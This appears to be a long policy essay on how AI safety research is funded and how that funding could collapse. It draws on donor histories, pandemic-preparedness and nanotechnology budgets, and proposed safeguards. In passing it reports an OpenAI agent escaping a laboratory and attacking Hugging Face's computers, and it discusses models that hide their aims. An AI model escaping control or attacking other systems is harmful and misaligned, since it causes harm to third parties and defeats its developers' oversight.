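A diagnostic model won't save anyone if patients and doctors don't trust it. British ministers made a similar argument when they announced their alignment grants. *AI as Normal Technology*, by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives several examples of trust affecting adoption. Fear of accidents produced a backlash against nuclear power in many countries, which most observers think severely limited the industry. Small drones spread rapidly in the United States after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules in 2016. A 2000 law that made electronic signatures valid helped people trust online business. New York City lost some of the public's trust when it released a poorly tested chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

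But people also adopt technologies that aren't safe. In the early decades of the car, few people thought manufacturers were responsible for safety. Social media grew enormously even though its companies arguably neglected safety. Safe technologies can also meet resistance. Kapoor and colleagues say this of self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison between transport and social media helps explain the difference. People can usually trace a plane crash to its cause, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. It is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm harmed a teenager, so the company loses little by ignoring the problem. A hospital can likewise trace a wrong diagnosis to the model that made it, and will pay for a more reliable one. But if a model is hiding its real aims, its customers may not notice until very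 late.

The adoption argument is therefore strongest for reliability and weakest for the deception detector. It is also consistent with the gaps that Delaney and colleagues found in companies' safety papers. Governments have a broader interest in safety. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) presents resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive national strategy. But a government that funds safety only to encourage adoption would have little reason to pay for work on dangers that customers can't see.

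### Building the protection first

Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should speed up technologies that reduce the risk of catastrophe and slow down those that increase it. He called this differential technological development. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors developed the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. They recommended advancing three kinds of technology: safety technologies, which make a dangerous technology less dangerous; defensive technologies, which protect people from it; and substitutes, such as low-emission energy, which do the same job with less risk.

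In AI, a deception detector is a safety technology and an outbreak detector is a defensive one. A narrow model that can only search for drugs might substitute for a general system that can also plan cyberattacks. So a funder who follows this principle would count some socially beneficial projects as prevention. The order in which technologies are developed matters because an outbreak detector is worth much more before an engineered virus spreads than a year afterwards.

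Narayanan and Kapoor describe a case where this already seems to work. Google added language models to its fuzzing tools, which find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Defenders can run these tools on their own systems and repair the flaws before anyone attacks. But attackers can use the same tools, and finding a flaw is often quicker than repairing it everywhere, as the owners of PHP websites found in 2026. A funder who wants to put protection first has to pay for the repairs as well as the search.

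The harder problem is knowing in advance which technologies protect people. Training on human feedback looked like a safety technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor say it was also "instrumental" in the commercial deployment of language models, which brought money into AI and sped up the race.

### Could safety research backfire?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, start with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks a bystander for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so the bystander should refuse. They argue that safety research may be like the chalk, and they need four premises:

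1. A safety failure will certainly happen. They suggest defining a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome.
3. Safety work makes AI more powerful by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

Anyone who accepts all four should oppose safety work. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

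The third premise is true of some safety work, such as training on human feedback. But a deception detector that leads a company to withdraw a model has the opposite effect. Safety work can also backfire because of how developers use it. Binder (2021) worries in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that selfish developers will accept larger gambles than humanity should. For example, if a developer would launch at a 10% risk of catastrophe but not at 30%, a technique that lowers the risk from 30% to 10% leads it to launch, which raises the danger to everyone else from zero to 10%.

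The three philosophers defend the first premise by arguing that safety has to be nearly perfect yet depends on fallible people, while destruction takes no precision. They add that even if protection and danger were evenly matched, an occasional lapse would be enough to cause disaster. This makes failure likely if AI keeps growing more powerful forever, but it isn't certain, since governments might stop that growth.

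The argument's bigger problem is that it considers only the first failure. Suppose that without safety work, a disaster kills 10,000 people in the second year. With safety work, the first disaster comes in the sixth year, when AI is much more powerful, and kills 160,000. The table shows the expected deaths, depending on what the early disaster would have led to.

| | The early disaster ends the danger | The early disaster changes nothing |
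|---|---|---|
| No safety work | 10,000 | 170,000 |
| Safety work only delays the first disaster | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Safety work also has an even chance of preventing it | 80,000 | 80,000 |

If an early disaster would end the danger, the philosophers are right, and even fairly successful safety work does harm. If developers would carry on after it, the larger, later disaster still comes, and safety work saves lives. If safety work has an even chance of preventing that later disaster, it is the better choice unless the early one has at least a 56% chance of ending the danger.

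Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that if withholding chalk is right for one climb, it is right for every climb. But they also call it "somewhat naive" to hope that even a large disaster would end all climbing. If they are right, a small disaster probably wouldn't end it either. Developers would more likely fix the fault and continue, and fixing the fault is itself safety work. Their argument is a good reason to be suspicious of safety research that mainly improves the product, but a poor reason to stop funding other safety research.

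### How much should we spend on safety?

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a figure that American agencies already use when they set safety rules, which is about $10 million for each life saved. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

The United States produces about $85,000 per person each year, so this is more than a year's output. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests that spending 5–10% of income each year could be appropriate. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

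The amount people would pay to remove a risk differs from the amount they should spend trying to remove it, because the spending may not work. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time and gives no weight to future generations. It also assumes that half of the risk can't be removed at any price, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. In his March 2025 draft, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how this figure changes when one assumption changes.

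| Assumption | Share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also tried 10 million random combinations of assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the cases, usually because the risk was very low or spending hardly reduced it.

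These percentages look far too high on Jones's own assumptions. Someone who would pay $100,000 to escape a 1% risk would pay $50,000 to escape half of it. Over ten years that is $5,000 a year, or 5.9% of GDP, which should be the most anyone would spend. The baseline answer is more than twice that, at $134,000 per person over ten years, and it reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000. This seems to be because the draft's equations compare the benefits of ten years of spending with the loss of one year's income. If we count the cost of all ten years, each of the first dollars buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero.

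A higher risk would justify more spending. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk and the cost counted in full, his other baseline assumptions justify spending about 8% of GDP a year. The justified amount can therefore range from nothing to trillions of dollars, depending on a probability that nobody knows well. Jones still concludes in the abstract of his published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. In the United States that would be about $290 billion, more than companies worldwide invested in AI in 2024.

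At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a $1 billion safety programme pays for itself if it reduces the chance of their extinction by one in 3.4 million. Jones's baseline implies a reduction of only about one in 8 million, but his formula treats the first billion dollars as hardly more useful than the hundredth billion. In a field as small as AI safety, the first billion would probably do much more good, because the best projects would get money first. This makes a strong case for spending a few billion dollars, though in Chuzeville's model the field still couldn't use that much well in 2028.

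Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They advise governments not to rely on the value of all future generations, because that argument would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now. Jones asks whether governments should fund safety research by taxing AI chips. Most of the cost would then fall on AI companies instead of hospital budgets.

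### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think calculations like Jones's are a bad basis for policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but there are no past cases of AI catastrophe and no precise model of it. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observations ruled it out. The risk of such a catastrophe may also turn out to be zero, so they want research to find out whether it is.

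Meanwhile, they would spend money on resilience. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training it to refuse won't help much. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, recommends AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these measures would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless.

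*AI as Normal Technology* opposes strict limits on who can have powerful AI. It argues that rival developers can match the leading models within months, and that a defence that depends on a few companies fails completely if one model leaks. But it admits that some of its own proposals, such as releasing models for anyone to use, would make a superintelligence harder to control. It recommends pursuing these cautiously and changing course if necessary. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that would not make AI like earlier technologies.

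Narayanan and Kapoor expect that nobody will give an unreliable system an important job, because it will already have failed at less important ones. That argument doesn't cover a model that causes harm inside its developer's laboratory before any customer uses it, as OpenAI's did when it attacked Hugging Face. Stronger defences at Hugging Face might have stopped the attack, though, so the incident supports spending on both defences and preventive safety research. Narayanan and Kapoor also call deception by AI "a mere engineering problem", but solving engineering problems takes people and money, and they say that defenders' advantage depends partly on how much we invest in examining models' internal workings. Someone who agreed with them about the size of the risk could still fund the deception detector.

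Governments may well neglect resilience, because restricting a few AI companies takes one decision, while protecting thousands of hospitals and water companies takes new laws, money and cooperation between agencies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) adds that the benefits of resilience are spread across society while the costs fall on a few organisations. Mengesha finds the same neglect in AI companies' safety policies, which concentrate on preventing failures and give little detail on who will coordinate the response when prevention fails. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Not all new funding neglects it, however. Britain's October 2026 Budget gave resilience more than twice as much as it gave the AI Security Institute, and the OpenAI Foundation has put its safety grants inside a resilience programme.

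## What could bring on a safety winter, and what would prevent one?

Funding for both resilience and model safety rose in 2026. Much of it depends on conditions that could change within a year or two, such as high share prices, a handful of willing donors and voters who remember the attack on Hugging Face. The AI safety field has already been through one market crash and one donor's bankruptcy. Other fields that fund prevention have longer histories, and their budgets give some idea of how funding changes over a decade without a major incident.

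### A fall in AI share prices

A crash would shrink safety donors' wealth just as the public lost interest in AI's dangers. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* applies this concern to outside scrutiny of AI companies. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, received the grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient's money comes mainly from a Facebook fortune, but much of the next wave of funding will come from shares in the companies that groups like Redwood examine. If those shares fell, funding for AI audits would shrink just as the case for them grew stronger.

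The 2022 crash is a partial test. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, lost almost half the value of its available assets that year, as Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. It still recommended over $650 million in grants, up from roughly $400 million in 2021, so its giving as a share of its assets about tripled. It did scale back one plan, for global health, which is on the social-benefit side. GiveWell's charities got $350 million instead of the $500 million that Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned, while its grants for AI safety and other long-term risks grew.

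Donors who spend a small part of their wealth each year have a lot of room to keep giving through a crash. The $1 billion that the OpenAI Foundation approved is 0.6% of its assets. If OpenAI's shares lost 80% of their value, the same $1 billion would be 3%, which most foundations would consider modest. A crash would mainly remove increases that donors haven't made yet. Halving Chuzeville's projected $6.84 billion for 2028 would leave $3.4 billion, still nearly four times what he thinks the field could use well that year.

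Groups that hire people while counting on donations they haven't received are most at risk. Safety teams inside companies are also exposed, because a manager who has to cut costs can close a team in a week. But a crash would probably lower researchers' pay and the price of chips, so each remaining dollar would buy more research.

### The loss of a major donor

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly $1 billion, and by 1 September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). About a fifth of that, $32 million, was for AI safety. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* repeats a much larger New York Times count of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI organisations, but $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic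 rather than a grant, and the rest is close to the Future Fund's $32 million.

FTX failed that November. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed. Nobody seems to have published the unpaid total, so $32 million is roughly the most that safety projects can have lost directly. Five months later, Howcroft (2023) reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that researchers at leading universities were still without promised money and that a Cambridge student had dropped out. Others were trying to repay grants they had already received before anyone could order them to.

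Open Philanthropy's first reaction made the shortage worse. With more applicants and less wealth, it paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and related work in November, though it kept its existing promises and made exceptions for urgent cases. Within days it also published *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, which invited applications from people whose FTX money had never arrived or who wanted to set aside what they had received for FTX's creditors.

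The pause lasted less than two months. Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* describes how staff set a new standard by ranking nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, and working out how far down the list they could afford to go. About 55% of Open Philanthropy's own past grants, by value, would have met it. Open Philanthropy still expected its total giving on these risks to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects had lost their funder.

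FTX's collapse didn't cause a safety winter. Giving to AI safety in the strict sense was almost twice as high in 2025 as in 2022. No total is available for 2023, so the depth of the dip is unknown. But the recovery depended on Open Philanthropy, which was giving more than twice as much to AI safety as FTX had promised. In 2022, no other donor could have made up for the loss of Open Philanthropy in the same way.

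Donors can also stop giving while they still have the money. Open Philanthropy later apologised to grantees when Moskovitz and Tuna decided to drop several smaller causes that made up less than 5% of their annual giving. It also said the couple would be more involved in some grant decisions that staff had recently made alone. These changes were small, and the couple planned to give more overall. But if they changed their minds about funding AI safety, they could do the field more damage than FTX's collapse did.

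### Quiet years after a disaster

Public money for prevention has a different weakness, because people forget. Pandemic preparedness is a good comparison because the United States has run the same two programmes since the early 2000s, one paying state and city health departments to prepare for emergencies and the other paying hospitals. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Big Cities Health Coalition's *PAHPA* (2024), named after the law behind the programmes, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act.

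| Fiscal year | Recent emergency | Health departments | Hospitals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Terrorist and anthrax attacks, 2001 | 850 | 500 | 1,350 |
| 2006 | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | 766 | 460 | 1,226 |
| 2010 | Swine flu, 2009 | 698 | 391 | 1,089 |
| 2011 | | 614 | 353 | 967 |
| 2015 | Ebola, 2014 | 612 | 232 | 844 |
| 2020 | Covid-19 | 623 | 232 | 855 |
| 2023 | | 662 | 240 | 902 |
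| 2024 | | 654 | 240 | 894 |

These budgets jumped only once, after 2001, and then fell by 34% in cash terms, although people often describe this history as a cycle of jumps after each outbreak followed by falls. Swine flu raised them by less than 4%, for one year. Covid-19 raised them by 5.5% over three years, which was less than inflation.

The cycle occurs in emergency funding, which Congress approves separately and which runs out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) counted $425 million for the worst gaps in hospitals and clinics across three outbreaks (avian flu in 2006, swine flu and Ebola). During the Zika outbreak of 2016, Congress took more than 200 days to respond to the president's request for funds. Covid-19 brought far more money, and Dawn O'Connell, then the official in charge of preparedness, worried about how to keep what that money had built.

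The decline was also slow. The largest cut in any one year after 2003 was 11%, and the average up to 2014 was about 4%, so no single year would have looked like a collapse. AI safety could lose a third of its public money in the same way, through a series of small annual cuts.

More recently the threat has been sudden. In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed ending the hospital programme, according to Infection Control Today's *The Chopping Block* (2025). A Texas official quoted in Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund wasteful* (2025) said the state was unlikely to replace its $20 million in the short term because it had already fixed its budget until August 2027. Congress has also let the preparedness act lapse. *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, from the association of state health officials (ASTHO), reports a leading biosecurity expert's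 complaint about the uncertainty.

AI safety is less exposed than pandemic preparedness to a loss of attention and funding in some ways, but more exposed in others. AI companies release stronger models every few months, whereas a virus doesn't become more capable between outbreaks, so a quiet decade is hard to imagine. Private donors and companies also pay for much AI safety work without waiting for Congress. And preparedness grants mostly pay for things like trained staff and exercises, which are lost when the money stops, while a published method for detecting deception is still available five years later. But every state has a health department and a governor to speak up for it, and AI safety institutes have no similar supporters. The pandemic comparison applies best to testing bodies like CAISI and Britain's institute, which need permanent staff. Britain's extra £120 million came after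 the incidents of 2026, and if the institute's ordinary budget is still higher in 2029, that will be a sign that the support has lasted.

### Warnings that seem not to come true

Safety advocates could also lose support if nothing terrible happens. Some forecasters expect AI progress to slow around 2030, when training runs may cost more than companies can pay. If it does, people who predicted superintelligence for that year would look foolish, and critics would also mock people who had never given a date.

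A few quiet years are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% or 1%. Five quiet years have a 59% chance of happening in the dangerous case (0.9⁵) and a 95% chance in the safer one (0.99⁵). After those five years, the funder should put the dangerous case at

0.59 / (0.59 + 0.95) = 38%

down from 50%. That is a good reason to spend a little less and a bad reason to stop. Legislators with an angry hearing to hold are unlikely to do the sum.

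American nanotechnology research shows what may happen to a safety budget when the feared harm stays out of the news. The government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate research on materials and devices between about 1 and 100 billionths of a metre in size. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015), the initiative's funding grew from $464 million in 2001 to a peak of $1.9 billion in 2010. Supporters promoted it for economic growth, national security and benefits to society. Some campaign groups said the government was rushing products to market without studying the risks to health and the environment, and at least one wanted a moratorium.

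The National Nanotechnology Initiative earmarked just 3.7% of its 2006 budget for health, safety and environmental research, according to a National Research Council report cited in EHS Today's *Official*. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) contains the later figures.

| Fiscal year | Whole initiative | "Responsible development" | Share |
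|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2,248 million | $53.9 million | 2.4% |
| 2025, estimated | $2,122 million | $49.1 million | 2.3% |
| 2026, requested | $1,449 million | $15.5 million | 1.1% |

Funding for nanotechnology safety research had hardly changed for years. *Funding*, a National Nanotechnology Initiative page about the 2010 budget, puts safety research since 2005 at over $350 million. If that covers six budgets, it is about $58 million a year, slightly more than in 2024 even before inflation. However, the share of the total going to applications grew from under 24% in 2016 to over 38% in 2024. The old and new figures aren't exactly comparable because the labels changed. The initiative's *Progress and Plans for NNI Agencies' Environmental, Health, and Safety (EHS) Investments* (2023) still used "EHS" for the safety category in 2019 and 2020.

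The president's 2026 budget request is alarming. It would cut responsible development by 71% and the rest of the initiative by 35%. The workplace safety institute, which spent $10.5 million on the subject in 2024, would get nothing. Congress is free to ignore the request, but it suggests that when a whole programme shrinks, a small safety item may shrink faster.

Enthusiasm for nanotechnology's benefits may have brought in money for safety rather than taken it away, because the government would probably have spent very little on nanotechnology safety without the initiative. AI also poses different risks. Regulators can assess nanoparticles product by product under existing food, drug and chemical laws, whereas AI systems have already broken out of a laboratory and attacked another company's computers. Nanotechnology safety was easy to overlook because there was no visible disaster, but this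 is no longer the case for AI.

### A backlash against safety money

Too much money could also do harm. Anton Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects many newly rich employees of AI companies to spend on politics because they think the government is handling AI badly. He compares the money to the Nile's yearly flood, which could ruin crops if farmers prepared too little or tried to take too much water. Washington has only a few AI safety advocacy groups, and most use similar tactics. If all the money went to them, opponents would have an easy target, and politicians might avoid the subject. He says heavy spending by the AI industry has already led some candidates to do so.

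Leicht's example is the Great American AI Act, a nearly 300-page draft bill from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened CAISI. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it because of that trade. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan, including one that showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht doubts the draft would have passed, and he worries more about the next politician who cares about safety but disagrees with the groups on something else.

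Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and the groups had a reasonable case for waiting, since state laws are strong and public concern was growing. There is little sign of a backlash so far, but most of the money he has in mind hasn't arrived. The political mandate would suffer first. One head of CAISI has already lost his post partly because he used to work at Anthropic, and the White House would find such reasons more easily if Anthropic's shareholders were funding its opponents' campaigns.

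### A guaranteed share of the budget

One way to protect preventive safety research is to reserve part of a popular programme's budget for it. The usual model is the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all of human DNA. Its American funders set aside 3–5% of their budgets for research on the project's ethical, legal and social consequences.

With a 5% floor, nanotechnology safety would have received $112 million in 2024, twice what it got, and $72 million in the 2026 request, nearly five times the amount requested. The 2026 figure is still 36% lower than the 2024 one because the total budget fell. A floor stops a programme from squeezing safety's share of its budget, but it does not protect safety funding from cuts to the programme as a whole. Applied to the Genesis Mission's $5 billion, a floor of 3–5% would provide $150–250 million, or 15–25 times CAISI's regular annual budget.

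A required minimum for safety spending can lead agencies to spend money badly. Suppose an agency must spend $112 million on safety and receives good proposals for $60 million. Its officials can fund weak projects with the other $52 million, or they can find ordinary research and call it safety. The second option would be easy, since Ren and colleagues found that half of the safety tests they examined mostly track general ability. Officials may also treat the minimum as a limit and spend no more than it requires.

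The preparedness grants have a similar problem. *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), by the US government's auditors at GAO, describes 34 activities that health departments must complete over five years and 29 for hospital programmes. Yet the federal health department doesn't collect information on whether recipients can do the 19 things these activities are meant to prepare them for, such as treating mass casualties. It has accepted the auditors' advice to start. A safety floor would need tests of results from the beginning, and letting recipients carry unspent money forward would remove much of the pressure to waste it.

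In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, and his co-authors called for far more, asking large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. If half of that went to research, the share Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's compute in 2025, a third of the research spending would be about $6.7 billion a year. That is seven times what Chuzeville thinks the whole field could use well in 2028. Companies could absorb more than his estimate suggests, because safety experiments can use chips as well as people. But if they jumped to a third within a year, they would relabel a lot of product work as safety, such as training on human feedback, which they do anyway.

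A voluntary target for safety research would probably fail, as OpenAI's promise of compute to its Superalignment team did. Any target would have to define safety research narrowly, rise in steps and let outsiders check the accounts.

### Duties in law

Laws last longer than public concern, but a law that only permits spending doesn't guarantee any. Congress passed the preparedness act in 2006 and renewed it in 2013 and 2019, each time setting an amount it could spend per year. The table compares those amounts for the two programmes with the grants awarded in the following fiscal year.

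| Act | Amount authorised per year | Grants awarded | Awarded as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $1,298 million | $1,142 million (2007) | 88% |
| 2013 | $1,016 million | $841 million (2014) | 83% |
| 2019 | $1,070 million | $855 million (2020) | 80% |

Hospital grants in 2020 were only 60% of the authorised amount, though agencies may have kept some of the difference for their own running costs. CAISI's supporters should therefore not expect the full $20 million a year from the House bill, even if it becomes law.

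Legal duties on companies are more durable. A developer that must pay for an annual audit under Illinois law has to do so even if share prices fall, donors leave or ministers lose interest. If such laws had been in force in 2025, companies that missed the deadline they agreed to in Seoul for publishing safety frameworks would have faced consequences. The laws also create steady work for evaluators, which might keep some of them in the field during a bad year.

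Legal requirements also have drawbacks. Companies may hire lawyers to satisfy the wording when they could have hired researchers, and the rules may go out of date. Audits also won't fund research that no company needs in order to comply, such as the work on model organisms that Delaney and colleagues found so neglected. A single federal law like the one in the Trahan–Obernolte draft would be simpler and would cover every state, but a later Congress could repeal it. Persuading fifty state legislatures would be much harder, which is a good argument for the untidy arrangement the country has now.

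### More donors, and savings

The FTX collapse suggests that a field needs a second large donor, and in 2022 it had one. But several donors are safer than one only if their fortunes don't fall together. Suppose four donors give equal amounts and each one's wealth typically moves by 40% in a year. If their fortunes are independent, their combined wealth typically moves by 20%. If they all hold AI shares and the correlation between any two of them is 0.8, it moves by

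40% × √(1/4 + 3/4 × 0.8) = 37%

In an AI crash, funding from Anthropic's founders, its employees and the OpenAI Foundation would largely fall together. A donor whose money came from shipping or groceries would add more protection than another AI millionaire, though such donors have less reason to care about AI safety and will take longer to persuade.

Leicht also wants the organisations to vary politically, so that donors of different views can find a group that shares them. This would make it harder to portray safety as one faction's cause. But safety groups would sometimes pay for advertisements against each other, and a legislator who heard incompatible safety positions might do nothing.

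An endowment, a fund that an organisation invests and spends slowly, would protect safety research from all of these risks. Open Philanthropy's staff calculated that if investments earn 5% a year after inflation, a fund that spends 8% of its starting value every year lasts about 20 years, one that spends 5.5% lasts about 50, and one that spends slightly less than 5% lasts forever. To replace the $220 million that donors gave to strict safety in 2025, an endowment would need about $2.75 billion to last 20 years or $4.5 billion to last forever. The larger sum is under 3% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. The trustees would have to sell the AI shares, or a fall in their price would shrink the endowment too.

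Money held in an endowment doesn't fund research now. If the next five years matter most, a donor who locks up $4.5 billion to spend $220 million a year has made a serious mistake, and Gan's model suggests that early research is worth more. The case for an endowment is stronger if the field can't absorb the money yet, because it would otherwise sit in a donor-advised fund.

A reserve equal to two years of giving at the 2025 level would be cheaper, at $440 million. It would keep projects running through a funding gap like the one after FTX collapsed, when some researchers were still waiting after five months. Someone would have to decide in advance when the reserve could be used, or its managers would spend it in the first year that felt difficult.

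### Separate tracks at summits

In a commentary for RUSI, Campos and Touzet suggest a two-track summit, an idea they credit to a report from Oxford. Two tracks would have given the scientists' report on risk a place on the main programme in Paris. They would also have answered Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry about groups with different causes competing for the same two days.

An official risk track may not have achieved much. The host sets the programme, so a French government that didn't want to talk about risk could have given the track a small room and no ministers. In New Delhi, AI Safety Connect's event served as an unofficial second track and attracted ministers and the head of the OECD. An official track would have been more useful if governments had used it to check whether companies had kept the promises they made in Seoul.

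The 1955 Geneva conference that Campos and Touzet admire is also evidence against separate tracks for benefits and risks. By their account, it drew attention to nuclear safety because governments came to share knowledge about civilian uses, and the people discussing the benefits and the dangers were in the same meetings. Two tracks might separate them. Poorer countries that came for the sessions on hospitals and crop forecasts would have less reason to hear about loss of control, and might come to see the risk track as meant only for countries that own the models. A joint opening and closing session would reduce this problem.

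Campos and Touzet propose setting up a new forum for AI risk if two tracks fail. They also see potential for a partnership between Britain and the European Union, which were both still working on AI risk when the summit's focus moved elsewhere. The partnership would involve fewer countries than a summit, but their governments could commit staff and money, which a summit agenda cannot do.
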